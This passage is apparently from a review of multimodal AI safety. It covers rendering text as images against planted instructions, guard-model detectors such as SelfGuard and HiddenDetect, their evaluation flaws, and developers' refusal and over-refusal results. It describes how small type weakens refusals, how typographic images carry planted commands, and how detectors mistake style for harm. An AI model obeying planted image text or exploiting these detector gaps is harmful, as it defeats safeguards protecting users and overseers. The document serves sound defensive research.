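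Rendering can lower success rates more when every character matters. On 100 software repair tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. An edit to a program must match the existing code exactly, so one misread character can make an otherwise correct edit fail. In customer-service tasks, the same three models lost only 0.9 to 2.1 points.

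Models can also have trouble combining information from rendered text. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen answered the original questions almost as well when the documents were rendered as when they were typed. On new questions that required information from two separate passages, its score fell from 59.2 to 36.7. Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed no such loss.

Services typically charge about ten times as many tokens for an image as for the text it replaces. But most of an assistant's input is typed instructions and tool descriptions, so rendering never more than doubled the total cost in Zhang and colleagues' measurements. Packing more text into each image could reduce the cost, but this requires smaller type, and Song and colleagues found that text between about 6 and 19 pixels high often weakened refusals of harmful requests. Liu and colleagues found that larger type made Qwen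 more likely to obey a planted command, so a developer choosing a type size has to test for both problems as well as ordinary performance.

#### How long the protection may last

Rendering text as an image probably helps because of how models are trained. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions in images, with no examples of attacks. Planted instructions in images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Developers could weaken the defence in the same way by training assistants to follow instructions on screens.

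Rendering also offers no protection when the document is already an image, such as a screenshot or scanned letter, because the command is already in the form the defence would produce.

### Detectors and the look of the text

A guard model can screen an image before the main model answers. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on harmless pairs of images and typed prompts, and on versions of those pairs altered to imitate attacks. The detector gives each input separate scores for mismatch between the image and prompt, harmful concepts, and suspicious formatting. It flags the input if the combined score exceeds a threshold.

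Such a detector might learn that attacks usually contain writing and flag every image of text. To test for this, Jing and colleagues altered *FigStep* images by changing the font, size and colour or covering part of the text. They compared these harmful images first with ordinary harmless image questions, then with harmless XSTest requests rendered in the same style and altered in the same ways.

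The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful input a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Compared with ordinary harmless inputs | Compared with harmless text in the same style |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 0.967 | 0.592 |
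| JailDAM | 0.826 | 0.545 |
| HiddenDetect-7B | 0.810 | 0.170 |

HiddenDetect-13B looked excellent in the first comparison but was only slightly better than chance in the second. Much of its apparent ability to detect harm may have come from recognising the style of the images. HiddenDetect-7B usually scored harmless text higher than harmful text, perhaps because XSTest requests contain alarming words. These problems show up with the matched images because the presence of text no longer separates the two groups.

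#### The typed prompt may still give the answer away

SelfGuard's near-perfect result should also be tested with the same typed prompt for harmful and harmless images. Each harmless image came with a typed request to answer the question in it, but Jing and colleagues do not say whether the harmful images did too. If the prompts differed, SelfGuard could have separated the groups without reading the images, especially since it scores prompts partly on suspicious formatting.

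SelfGuard wrongly flagged 18.3% of harmless image questions when Jing and colleagues added alarming words, yet it separated harmful text from alarming but harmless XSTest requests almost perfectly. Different inputs and thresholds may explain the gap, but so could different typed prompts. Using the same typed prompt with every image would show whether the prompts were responsible.

The results also combine all the changes to the lettering, so they do not show whether small type or covered words caused more errors. SelfGuard uses the CLIP-L/14 image encoder, whose standard version accepts images of 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, 20-pixel type in a 1,024-pixel square would shrink to 4.4 pixels and could become illegible to the detector. *FigStep* uses large print, so it does not test whether this happens.

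#### Choosing a threshold

An AUROC does not show how many harmless inputs a working system would block. In another test, Jing and colleagues used unusual but harmless inputs, including long questions and prompts with formal templates. SelfGuard caught 99.1% of the harmful inputs but flagged 20.2% of the harmless ones. JailDAM caught 99.5% of the harmful inputs and flagged 34.9% of the harmless ones.

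In one test, raising SelfGuard's threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 reduced the share of harmful inputs it caught from 91.7% to 68.8%. A threshold chosen for ordinary photographs may therefore perform poorly on rendered text, even if the detector usually scores harmful inputs higher than harmless ones.

Broad image benchmarks reveal less about embedded text. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 score of 92.4% for its larger guard model on five image benchmarks, compared with 38.8% for Llama Guard 4. F1 combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of flagged inputs that were harmful. An average across varied images cannot show how well the guard handles small or distorted writing. Four of the five benchmarks also come from collections that supplied training data for the GuardReasoner-Omni model, so the comparison favours it.

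### Developers' results for current models

OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Its tests included difficult requests from real use and from people trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 usually responds safely to harmful requests and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

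These overall results are useful because they cover both refusal and over-refusal, but they cannot show how a model's behaviour changes when the same request appears in an image instead of typed text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Tests of assistants that operate computers are more relevant, since these assistants often read screenshots. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It was also Anthropic's most robust model on an outside benchmark of planted instructions. However, a combined refusal rate does not separate harmful requests typed by the user from those that appeared on the screen, and resisting planted instructions is a different ability from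 refusing harmful requests.

Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions used on its claude.ai website. Researchers who send images directly to a model through a developer service may therefore measure weaker safeguards than website users encounter.

Some products add a guard, a separate model that reads images. OpenAI uses one with its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, to check all the text and images that enter the generator and then the finished picture. The second check can catch a harmful picture even if the guard misread the request.
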